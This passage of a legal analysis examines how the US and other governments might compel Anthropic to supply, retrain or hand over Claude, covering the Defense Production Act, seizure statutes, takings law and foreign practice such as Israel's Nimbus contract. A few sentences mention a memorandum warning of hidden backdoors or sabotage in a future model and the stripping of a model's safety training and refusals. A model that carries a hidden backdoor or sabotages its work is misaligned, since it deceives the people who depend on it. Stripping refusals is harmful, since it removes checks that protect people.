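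Commerce's own regulations favor the government less than the statute does. Under its stated policy, officials may use the allocation power only when supply is too small to meet defense needs through priority orders, or when priority orders would severely disrupt the economy. Claude is not scarce in the way aluminum was in 1951, because a copy for the Pentagon leaves nobody else with less. (The government might answer that the supply of Claude without restrictions is zero.)

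The rules on terms are also awkward for the government. The eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* bars a company from discriminating against an allocation order it receives, "such as by charging higher prices" or by changing its terms. The comparison is with the company's own earlier terms, so Anthropic could say it was treating the Pentagon exactly as before. Commerce can amend its regulations, but a court might be suspicious if Commerce did so during a dispute with one company.

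The government would probably have a slightly better than even chance of winning with this order if Commerce prepared it properly, and a worse chance if Hegseth acted alone. Winning would free officials from a contract clause but would not give them any technical ability they lacked.

### A retrained model

The Pentagon could go further and order Anthropic to train a version of Claude that no longer declines certain military requests. Such an order would depend on the fourth premise, that officials can demand a product the company does not make. Baker noted that the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, have read the Act this way. He disagreed, arguing that if Congress wanted officials to have this power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

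The Act's definition of services gives the government some support because it includes the development of a critical technology item, which arguably covers retraining a model. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov specifically for national security users, so officials could argue that adapting models for them is a service it already performs. The GM order is the nearest precedent, but a weak one because GM never challenged it.

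The priority power also does not extend to "contracts of employment," so the government could give orders to Anthropic but could not make its engineers stay. Retraining a leading model takes specialists who could easily find other jobs, and some might prefer to leave.

Rozenshtein compares this order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was asking for "authority that Congress chose not to confer." The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that helps courts carry out their other powers. The government would start from a better position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly authorizes it to compel companies. But a judge might be just as reluctant to make a company build something that contradicts its own product.

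Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any executive power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that Congress did so in Title I, whose whole purpose is to let presidents direct private industry, and that an order to one company about one product does not have vast importance.

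The first reply works well for priority orders but badly for retraining, because Congress clearly authorized only some kinds of compulsion. The second depends on how a court describes the claim. The claim is small if it is described as an order to remove two kinds of refusal from one model, but large if it is described as a power to make any company redesign any product whenever the president thinks it would help national defense.

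Anthropic's other constitutional objection would be that the order compels speech. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles and could argue that choosing what the model should decline is an editorial judgment, like a newspaper's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by social media companies about which posts to show are protected expression. On this view, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would force the company to teach Claude the opposite of what the company believes.

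The government could reply that several justices in *Moody* doubted how far that protection extends to algorithms. It could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' speech for the schools'. A model on a classified network answers only government users, who would know that their own department had ordered the changes. This reply is strong for the model's answers but weaker for the training itself, since Anthropic's staff might have to write new principles and examples that they object to.

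Apple made a similar argument in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before a court ruled. Judges usually avoid a constitutional question if they can decide a case on the statute. They could probably do that here, because the government's reading of the Act is doubtful enough to reject.

### The threat of February 24

By the time Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, several other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Hegseth said he would use the Act if Anthropic did not agree by Friday. Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought Hegseth was probably threatening Title I. He expected Anthropic to respond to a formal order by complying under protest and asking a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get.

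Rozenshtein also thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Baker had observed that officials can sometimes get what they want just because they might have the power. But Amodei refused, and the government excluded Anthropic the next day without issuing an order under the Act.

Officials do not appear to have explained publicly why they dropped the threat. They may have had little use for an order. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude and up to six months to replace them, and OpenAI announced its own agreement the day after the exclusion. An order for future versions would have kept the military dependent on a supplier Hegseth wanted to be rid of and given Anthropic a quick chance to test the Act in court.

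The threat may not have disappeared completely. A rated order could have given legal force to Trump's warning that Anthropic must help during the phase-out.

### Whether a company can be both essential and a security risk

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a security risk. Rozenshtein also found the positions difficult to reconcile, and Judge Lin later took the threat to compel supply as a sign that officials did not believe Anthropic was a risk.

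But a product can be both essential and risky. For years the US launched military satellites on rockets with Russian engines. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted purchases of the engines but let the military keep using some until American companies had built a replacement. Officials wanted to replace the engines because they depended on a supplier they distrusted. Hegseth could have described Claude the same way, and his six-month phase-out is consistent with that view.

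He could also say that he never meant to take both measures. He told Anthropic to agree or face one or the other, and a negotiator can threaten two measures that he would not combine.

These replies work if the risk was that Anthropic would refuse lawful missions, but much less well if the risk was sabotage. A binding order might reduce the risk of refusal, and if it did not, the Pentagon could still move to another supplier. But an official who believes that a company may hide a defect in its next model has no good reason to force it to train that model, because doing so would give the company both an opportunity and a motive for sabotage. Michael's memorandum warning of hidden backdoors is dated six days after Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic keep supplying the model.

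## Seizure and other emergency powers

A company that must fill an order under the Defense Production Act still runs its own business. In a seizure, the government could take a copy of an AI model's weights (the trained parameters), the data center where the model runs, or control of the whole company. None of this has happened to Anthropic, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made the possibility of seizure a public question.

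A government can also gain influence over a company by agreement. The Trump administration bought shares in the chipmaker Intel, with Intel's consent, using money Congress had set aside for the chip industry. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts such deals with President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which led to the main Supreme Court case on what a president may take without Congress's permission.

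### The steel seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers could not agree on new contracts. The United States was fighting in Korea, and President Truman feared that a strike would cut off the steel needed for weapons. On April 8, 1952, a few hours before a nationwide strike was due to begin, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills under his direction. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer.

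The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the companies. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reprints, Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Truman's lawyers did not rely on a statute. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Black also rejected the argument that the commander in chief may take private property to keep factories running during a war. He called that "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

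Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, in which he measured a president's power by what Congress had done about the subject. The last column shows how his categories apply to an order to hand over a model's weights.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Order to hand over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act | At its strongest | A seizure statute covers weights, and the president follows its steps |
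| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | Congress has left the seizure of software open |
| Opposed the act, expressly or by implication | "At its lowest ebb" | Congress has set conditions for seizures, and the president ignores them |

Jackson thought Truman's power was at its lowest ebb because Congress had already provided ways to take property and handle strikes, and Truman had used none of them. The government could seize a plant that disobeyed compulsory orders, or condemn property, which means forcing a sale through the courts. Congress had also set procedures for strikes that threatened the wider economy.

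A president who demanded weights without citing a statute would probably be in the same position. Government lawyers could argue that Congress has left the question open because it has never considered model weights. They could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute expressly allowed it. But Congress has set conditions for taking over defense suppliers' facilities, and it let the seizure power in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953, which suggests that it has not been indifferent to such seizures. The Supreme Court also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow" in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

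*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) reported that Anthropic invoked *Youngstown* in its March complaint against the government's measures. Judge Lin rejected the separation-of-powers claim under *Dalton v. Specter*. In *Dalton*, the Supreme Court distinguished *Youngstown* because Truman's lawyers had conceded that they had no statutory authority. A president who wanted a company's weights would therefore cite a statute, even one that offered weak support. The company would then sue the official who carried out the order and argue that the statute did not allow the order.

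### The statutes a president could cite

| Power | When the government can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plant seizure under the Military Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. § 3816) | After a company fails to fill a compulsory order for the armed forces, even in peacetime | The company's plant, mine or "other facility" |
| Industrial mobilization (10 U.S.C. § 4882) | In war or when war is imminent, after a company refuses an order | Plants that can make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" |
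| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | In a declared emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad | Dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 606) | After the president proclaims a war or threat of war or, for radio, another national emergency | Radio stations and facilities for wire communication |
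| All Writs Act (28 U.S.C. § 1651) | When a court needs help to carry out its own powers | People who can give that help |

The plant-seizure provision is the easiest to trigger, because the president needs neither a war nor an emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, he places an order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. If the order requires payments of more than $25 million, he must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days, during which either house may disapprove it. The Supreme Court struck down a similar one-house veto in 1983, so this one probably has no force. If the company then fails to deliver on time, or does not produce the kind or quality ordered, he may take "immediate possession" of its facility and operate it. Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years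 in prison.

Suppose the Pentagon ordered a copy of a new Claude model for $20 million, a price low enough to avoid the notice to Congress. Anthropic could argue that a model is neither an article nor a material. The Defense Production Act covers services and defines materials to include technical information, but the plant-seizure provision doesn't cover services or define materials that way. Anthropic could also deliver the model on time with its usage policy attached. The president can seize a plant over precedence, delivery, quality, quantity or price, and a usage restriction doesn't clearly fall under any of these grounds.

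Seizing the "facility" might not give the government much either. The president may seize only a facility of the company that failed to fill the order, and Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google. He could take over Anthropic's offices, but his officials would still need someone to give them access to the weights.

The mobilization statute, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, is broader in one respect because it lets the president order products that a company is "capable" of producing, even if it does not usually make them. This would help him demand a retrained model. But he can issue such orders only when the country is at war or about to be. The statute does not specify whether Congress must have declared the war, so government lawyers could have cited the fighting with Iran in 2026. They would have had more trouble showing that an AI developer's office is a plant equipped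 for "manufacturing" military supplies, a description that fits a chip factory much better.

### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) lets the U.S. president control transactions with a foreign connection. The president may "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or citizen has "any interest." The president may confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only if it belongs to foreigners who took part in or aided the hostilities or attack, which clearly excludes Anthropic's model weights.

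An order to transfer a copy is a closer question. Anthropic has foreign investors, and courts have sometimes interpreted "any interest" broadly. In 2002 an appeals court let the government freeze an American charity's assets because foreigners were meant to benefit from them. But shareholders don't normally own a company's property, and if a foreign shareholder were enough, the president could control almost any large American company. The government would also have to identify a foreign threat. It could cite China's progress in AI, but a domestic company's refusal of a contract term is not itself a foreign threat.

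The Supreme Court limited the Act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026, four days before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and a federal appeals court had ruled against him in August 2025. Six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. They described the Act's powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." An American company that supplies the Pentagon does not clearly fit either category.

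The ruling would not settle a case about model weights, because Congress never mentioned tariffs in the Act but expressly included the power to compel transfers. Chief Justice Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception for emergencies, but only two other justices joined that part, so it does not bind lower courts. Three more thought the ordinary reading of the Act was enough without the doctrine. A company could still quote Roberts, who repeated Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies."

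### Communications powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president take control of radio stations in any proclaimed national emergency, but he can take over wire facilities only in a war or threat of war, according to the U.S. Code. His control of wire facilities must end within six months after the war or threat ends. An old Justice Department opinion concluded that the president could take over the country's radio stations under the Act. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the section little used and largely forgotten.

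A data center's main work is computing answers, so calling it a facility for wire communication would be a stretch. A government lawyer might still make that argument because the center sends its answers to users over cables. Even if a court accepted it, the president would get the use or control of the facility and its equipment, which may not include a right to copy a customer's software stored there. The section would be more useful for cutting a hosted model off from the internet than for acquiring it.

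### The All Writs Act and Apple

Rozenshtein calls the All Writs Act of 1789 a gap-filling procedural statute. The FBI tested its limits after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Investigators had legal authority to search one attacker's iPhone but could not unlock it. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's defenses against repeated passcode guesses.

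Apple objected that the order would make it weaken its own product. The FBI dropped the case the next month, after an outside party helped it open the phone. A New York magistrate judge refused a similar request in a drug case, even though that phone ran an older system that Apple knew how to get into. Neither decision binds other courts.

The Act would be even less useful for obtaining a model. The FBI had a search that a court could assist, whereas the Pentagon wanted Claude for its own operations and had no case before a court. Prosecutors with a warrant for a suspect's conversations with Claude might use the Act to get technical help from Anthropic, but they would get only the conversations, not the model's weights.

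### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A company's claim for seized model weights would probably depend on their status as trade secrets. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explained that trade secrets are often the only legal protection AI companies have. A mathematical process produces the weights, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents cover only sufficiently specific inventions, and it is unclear whether the Takings Clause protects patents at all.

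The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides while a statute promised to keep it secret. The Court held that the agency could not use that data to approve competitors' products without compensating Monsanto. By that reasoning, a forced transfer of secret model weights would probably be a taking, though Musser warns that courts have decided few such cases.

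The amount would depend on what officials did with the copy. If they kept it secret and used it only for government work, Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else and would lose roughly a license fee. The Pentagon's earlier agreement, worth up to $100 million a year, gives a rough idea of that fee. If officials published the weights or gave them to a rival, they would destroy the secret, and the loss could approach the value of the business that depends on it.

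Compensation is harder to calculate when the government removes the usage restrictions from a copy it already has. Contract rights can be property, but when the government breaks a contract, the supplier normally has to seek damages for breach. Courts usually value property at what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and Anthropic does not sell exemptions from its two limits. A court might look at what rivals charge for models on "any lawful use" terms. It would probably award nothing for Anthropic's moral objections, because market value excludes an owner's personal reasons for refusing to sell.

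A takeover of the whole company could cost far more. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as rent for the plant. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival within days, so the government could owe much more than the "fair and just rental" due under the mobilization statute. Under section 706, the president sets the initial compensation. If he set it at $400 million and the owner objected, the owner would get $300 million and have to sue for the rest.

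A company usually cannot stop a lawful seizure by disputing the price, as long as it can sue for payment afterwards. The steel companies got an injunction, but the seizure of their mills was unlawful, and Justice Black doubted that they could recover compensation for an unauthorized taking. The government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, as when firefighters destroy a house to stop a fire. That exception fits poorly with a model that officials plan to use for months.

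### Using intellectual property without permission

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, patent and copyright owners can seek only money when the US government uses their inventions or works without permission, and they must sue for it in the Court of Federal Claims. The law also protects contractors who act with the government's authorization. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, US officials threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's patented antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price by about half.

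Section 1498 would let officials copy the human-written software that runs a model or use a patented training method. It does not cover trade secrets, and it would not let officials make a company hand over something it keeps on its own servers.

The section matters more once the government has a copy. If the Pentagon had kept running Claude after its license ended, or had used it for mass surveillance, Anthropic could have sought money for any infringement of its patents or copyrights. Contract claims against the federal government also normally lead to money, not a court order. So officials willing to break the contract and pay for it would have had little need to seize the copies already on their networks. They would have needed another power only to get new versions.

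### Weights without the engineers

A common practical objection is that a seized model would soon lose its value. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a leading lab for a few years, makes this case in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* He estimates that a seized model would fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months, and perhaps behind what skilled hobbyists can run at home within a year. If officials forced the lab to keep improving the model, he expects that staff would work more slowly and a few senior researchers would quit. He expects investors and customers to leave as well, so the government would control a company that was no longer among the leaders.

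His scenario is a thought experiment, and it assumes that rivals stay free to hire the researchers who leave. If the government took over several leading developers at once, those researchers would have fewer places to go. But his basic point about staff is plausible, because many leading researchers are already rich and California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

The government could not lawfully force the engineers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. The plant-seizure provision also keeps laws on employment standards in force at a seized plant. Congress can draft people into the armed forces, but the president's general authority to do so expired in 1973. The government could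 offer the engineers more money, though this might not persuade those who left on principle.

The objection is much weaker for a finished model on government servers. A copy of Claude that summarizes intelligence reports well in March will do so just as well in October. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude after the break with Anthropic, and parts of the military used it during that time without needing the company to keep it running. This is only partial evidence, since Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

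With direct access to the weights, government engineers could also retrain the model themselves instead of forcing Anthropic's staff to do it, which would avoid much of the dispute over compelled speech. Lee and colleagues argue that removing a model's safety training produces a fundamentally different and unpredictable system. This seems overstated, because users of open-weight models often remove refusals without losing much capability. The Pentagon would still need to test the altered model thoroughly before relying on it to choose targets.

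A finished model would probably lose its value fastest in cyber operations, where an opponent may have a newer one. A government that seized weights for that work would soon need a better model. Training one would require data, a great deal of computing power and researchers willing to work for the government.

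## Powers and practice in other countries

Most governments depend on technology from companies based abroad, a problem the Pentagon did not have with Anthropic. They have used three legal methods to get around a provider's objections. In an advance waiver, the provider agrees by contract not to enforce its usage restrictions against the state. A standing duty to assist is a statutory requirement that certain companies help the authorities on request. Requisition lets the state take property or services for public use, normally with compensation. The best-documented disputes concern cloud computing and encrypted storage, so they are only indirect evidence about AI models.

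### Israel's Nimbus contract

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide Israel's government with cloud computing and AI services. Israeli officials worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push the companies to cut the country off. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbade the companies to shut down their services or deny them to particular government bodies.

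Leaked Finance Ministry documents suggest that the companies gave up much more. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes an October 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, describes a final version of the contract. It reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that suspended service would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to a ministry analysis, Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

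These terms resemble the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, but they also prevent a supplier from applying restrictions it adopts later. If Google banned military facial recognition next year, it could apply the ban to other customers but not to Israel.

The contract also covers orders from foreign courts. If a US court made Google hand over Israeli data and keep the disclosure secret, Google would have to signal this to Israel by paying it 1,000 shekels within 24 hours. The amount is based on the country's dialing code, which is 1 for the US. For Italy, whose code is 39, it would be 3,900 shekels. Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that such signals could violate a court's secrecy order. Israeli officials had noted that their demands "might collide" with US law, and the contract cannot exempt Google from US court orders.

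Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong" but declined to say which demands it had accepted. It has long said that Israeli ministries agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Even if they do, that could mean little, because The Intercept reported that Nimbus has its own "adjusted" policies. Amazon denied having any process for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's Finance Ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law and called the agreements confidential. None of them specifically denied the ban on suspending service in the replies the article quotes. EFF, a US digital rights group, complained that Amazon ignored its letters about Nimbus and that Google kept promising answers.

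In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the Gaza war. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* says the military wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for facial recognition. Amazon said it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. In 2020 Amazon barred US police from using Rekognition to match faces in criminal investigations. If the leaked terms are accurate, it could not have imposed the same rule on the Israeli military.

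### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft had no such waiver in its contracts with the Israeli military. It had lost the Nimbus competition, reportedly partly because Google and Amazon were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft responded that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate (Microsoft, 2025). On September 25, the company's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry (Smith, 2025). *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (Crouse, 2025) reports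 that these included specific cloud storage and AI services. The rest of the ministry's business with Microsoft continued.

Microsoft hosted the service and could switch off the unit's access. It acted on information from journalists, even though the data was stored on its own servers. Cloud companies promise not to read customers' files, so a provider may know little about how a customer uses a service it hosts.

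The unit seems to have lost little, and the program probably continued without Microsoft. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center in early August, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, where the Nimbus terms would prevent a similar cutoff. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings arrived there.

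In June 2026, Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its security agency customers around the world and new channels for employees to report concerns (Adelson (2026), in *After the storm over the IDF and 8200*, published in Hebrew by the news site ynet).

### The UK's technical capability notices

In the United Kingdom, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. The home secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it.

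Section 255 of the same Act requires the home secretary to consult the company and consider the cost and technical feasibility before giving the notice. The company must then comply and may not reveal that the notice exists. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements.

Foreign companies have to comply too. The Home Office minister Lord Sharpe explained in a letter that a notice can cover conduct abroad, but that the company's service or system must have some connection to the UK (Sharpe (2024), in *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*). The government can seek an injunction against a company abroad only if the notice relates to intercepting communications or obtaining data about them, such as who contacted whom, and not if it relates to hacking into equipment.

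The main test is a dispute with Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts files in iCloud storage so that even Apple cannot read them. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice requiring it to provide access to the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world. Later that month Apple withdrew the setting for new users in the UK. Apple said it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would.

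The withdrawal still gave the British government much of what it wanted in the UK. New UK users lost the option of end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and device backups, so Apple can decrypt that data if it receives a warrant. Messages, passwords and health data remained end-to-end encrypted, and users in other countries kept the setting.

Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges refused in April 2025 (Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). A later court filing described the notice as covering iCloud customers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The filing is only limited confirmation,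 because the tribunal had told the two sides to prepare "assumed facts" for the hearing.

The US government intervened on Apple's behalf. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported on October 1 that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes the new order as aimed at British users and adds that the tribunal soon dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed.

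Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. On November 19 the tribunal allowed public confirmation that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). According to Crane's summary of the ruling in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (2026), the government had failed to show that confirming the notice would harm national security. The judges inferred that officials had already broken their own silence by authorizing press briefings.

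The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal allowed confirmation only that the notice exists, and the public still knows of its scope only through press reports. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group challenging the notices alongside Privacy International, went further when it announced that the government had been "forced to confirm" an order to break Apple's encryption. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

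A technical capability notice under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act would do little against a usage restriction like Anthropic's. Only postal and telecommunications operators can receive one, but the Act defines telecommunications broadly, so a company that hosts a chatbot might qualify. The Home Office might then make it keep the ability to hand over users' conversations. But the notice has to support surveillance powers such as interception warrants, so the home secretary could not use one to make Anthropic let the British army choose targets with Claude.

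### Chinese law and the evidence of its use

China imposes much broader duties to assist. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the necessary help. Someone who obstructs their lawful work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. The law does not mention AI, define how much help a company must give, or require a judge to approve the request. China's cybersecurity law also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies.

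Lawyers and scholars disagree about how much Article 7 lets the state demand. In a 2018 declaration for the equipment maker Huawei, Chinese lawyers told US regulators that the law does not let the state order a company to plant backdoors. They could point to Article 8, which tells intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little because a company could hardly refuse in practice. His argument is persuasive, since no independent court would be likely to protect a Chinese company that defied the security services.

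China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 adds a power of requisition, but only after the national legislature's standing committee has decided on a general or partial mobilization. If government stocks then prove insufficient, local governments can requisition civilian "facilities, equipment, sites and other materials" in return for compensation. This plainly covers data centers. The 2010 text does not mention software or data, so an order for a model's weights would depend on a broad reading of "other materials," which officials would probably be granted in wartime.

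There seems to be no public case of Beijing using either law to override an AI company's usage restrictions. An unnamed US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. If true, this is evidence of cooperation, not compulsion. The military also has little reason to compel DeepSeek to supply models whose weights anyone can download. But an order to an AI company would probably stay secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the government has never issued one.

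### Requisition in France and priority orders in the EU

France rewrote its requisition powers in August 2023 in a military spending law. The amended defense code lets the cabinet order requisitions by decree when it sees a "current or foreseeable" threat to essential national activities, the population, the country's territory or its institutions. A threat that triggers France's international defense commitments is also enough, so an attack on an ally could justify a requisition. In urgent cases, the prime minister can act alone to protect national defense.

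The decree can cover any person or company and all goods and services needed to meet the threat, which makes it broader than the US statutes on plant seizure. A French AI developer would struggle to argue that its model is neither a good nor a service. Officials may use the decree only if they have no other adequate means available in time, and they must compensate the owner.

The French power also covers individuals, so France, unlike the United States, could in principle order a developer's engineers to keep working. The European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labor but makes an exception for service in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. A court might doubt that a dispute over license terms is such an emergency.

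The 2023 law also lets the government make companies with defense contracts fill military orders before other work, much like a US rated order. In March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, said he did not rule out requisitions or priority orders to speed up missile production. France does not appear to have used these powers on an AI developer. In January 2026 its armed forces announced an ordinary agreement with Mistral AI, the leading French developer.

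The European Union's own powers are narrower and mostly concern physical goods. Under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, the European Commission can ask companies to prioritize orders for goods that are scarce in a crisis. The national governments must first declare an emergency, and the rules exclude defense products. A company may decline, but if it accepts, it must fill these orders ahead of its other contracts. The 2023 Chips Act lets the Commission impose priority orders on certain chip factories during a declared shortage. These are mainly factories whose owners applied for a special status under the Act and accepted the risk of such orders in exchange for the benefits of that status.

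Neither EU law would help an army remove a usage restriction, though the Chips Act might help a government get the chips to run a model.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." Member countries' governments insisted on keeping control of national security. The exclusion applies whether a public agency or a private company runs the system. If the police later use a military system to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use.

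The AI Act's military exclusion does not override a provider's usage restrictions. It exempts armies and their suppliers from the Act's duties, such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it neither gives an army a license to use a model nor cancels a contract. Suppose the Belgian army buys a model under terms that forbid using it to choose targets. If an officer uses it for targeting, the army breaches the contract without violating the AI Act.

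Elsewhere, the Act assumes that providers set such limits. Developers of general-purpose models must include their acceptable use policies in the technical documentation they keep for regulators and in the information they give to companies that build on their models. The Act does not restrict what those policies forbid.

### When the provider is foreign

A government's power over a foreign provider depends heavily on where the model runs. The answers in the table are interpretations, and they assume that a European government wants to use an American company's model for a purpose the company forbids.

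| Legal design | Model runs in the US | Model runs in a local data center | State holds a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance waiver | The state can claim damages after a cutoff, but the service may still stop | A local court may order the provider's subsidiary to keep serving | The state can keep using its copy without breaching the contract |
| Duty to assist | The provider may leave the market instead | Local staff must obey but may lack access to the model | Useful mainly for updates |
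| Requisition | Almost nothing local to take | The state can take the servers, but may be unable to decrypt the model | The state gains a legal right to keep using its copy |

A waiver seems the most useful of the three because the provider accepts it voluntarily and courts in many countries will enforce a contract. But the state has to ask for it before it depends on the provider, and it needs enough business to offer. Israel was offering a $1.2 billion deal, and the two companies were competing with others for it. A small country that wants a few thousand chatbot accounts will probably have to accept the standard terms.

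A duty to assist works only on companies that want to stay in the country. Apple makes a lot of money in the UK, yet it removed a feature there rather than weaken it for everyone. Other states reduce this problem by requiring a local operator. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data and the encryption keys to a company owned by a provincial government, so officials can make demands on an organization that cannot leave China.

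Taking control of a subsidiary can backfire if the subsidiary depends on its owner abroad. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of goods against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, to stop it from moving production and know-how abroad. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November. An AI developer's European office would be even easier to isolate, because it may hold no copy of the model and the parent company could cut off its access within minutes.

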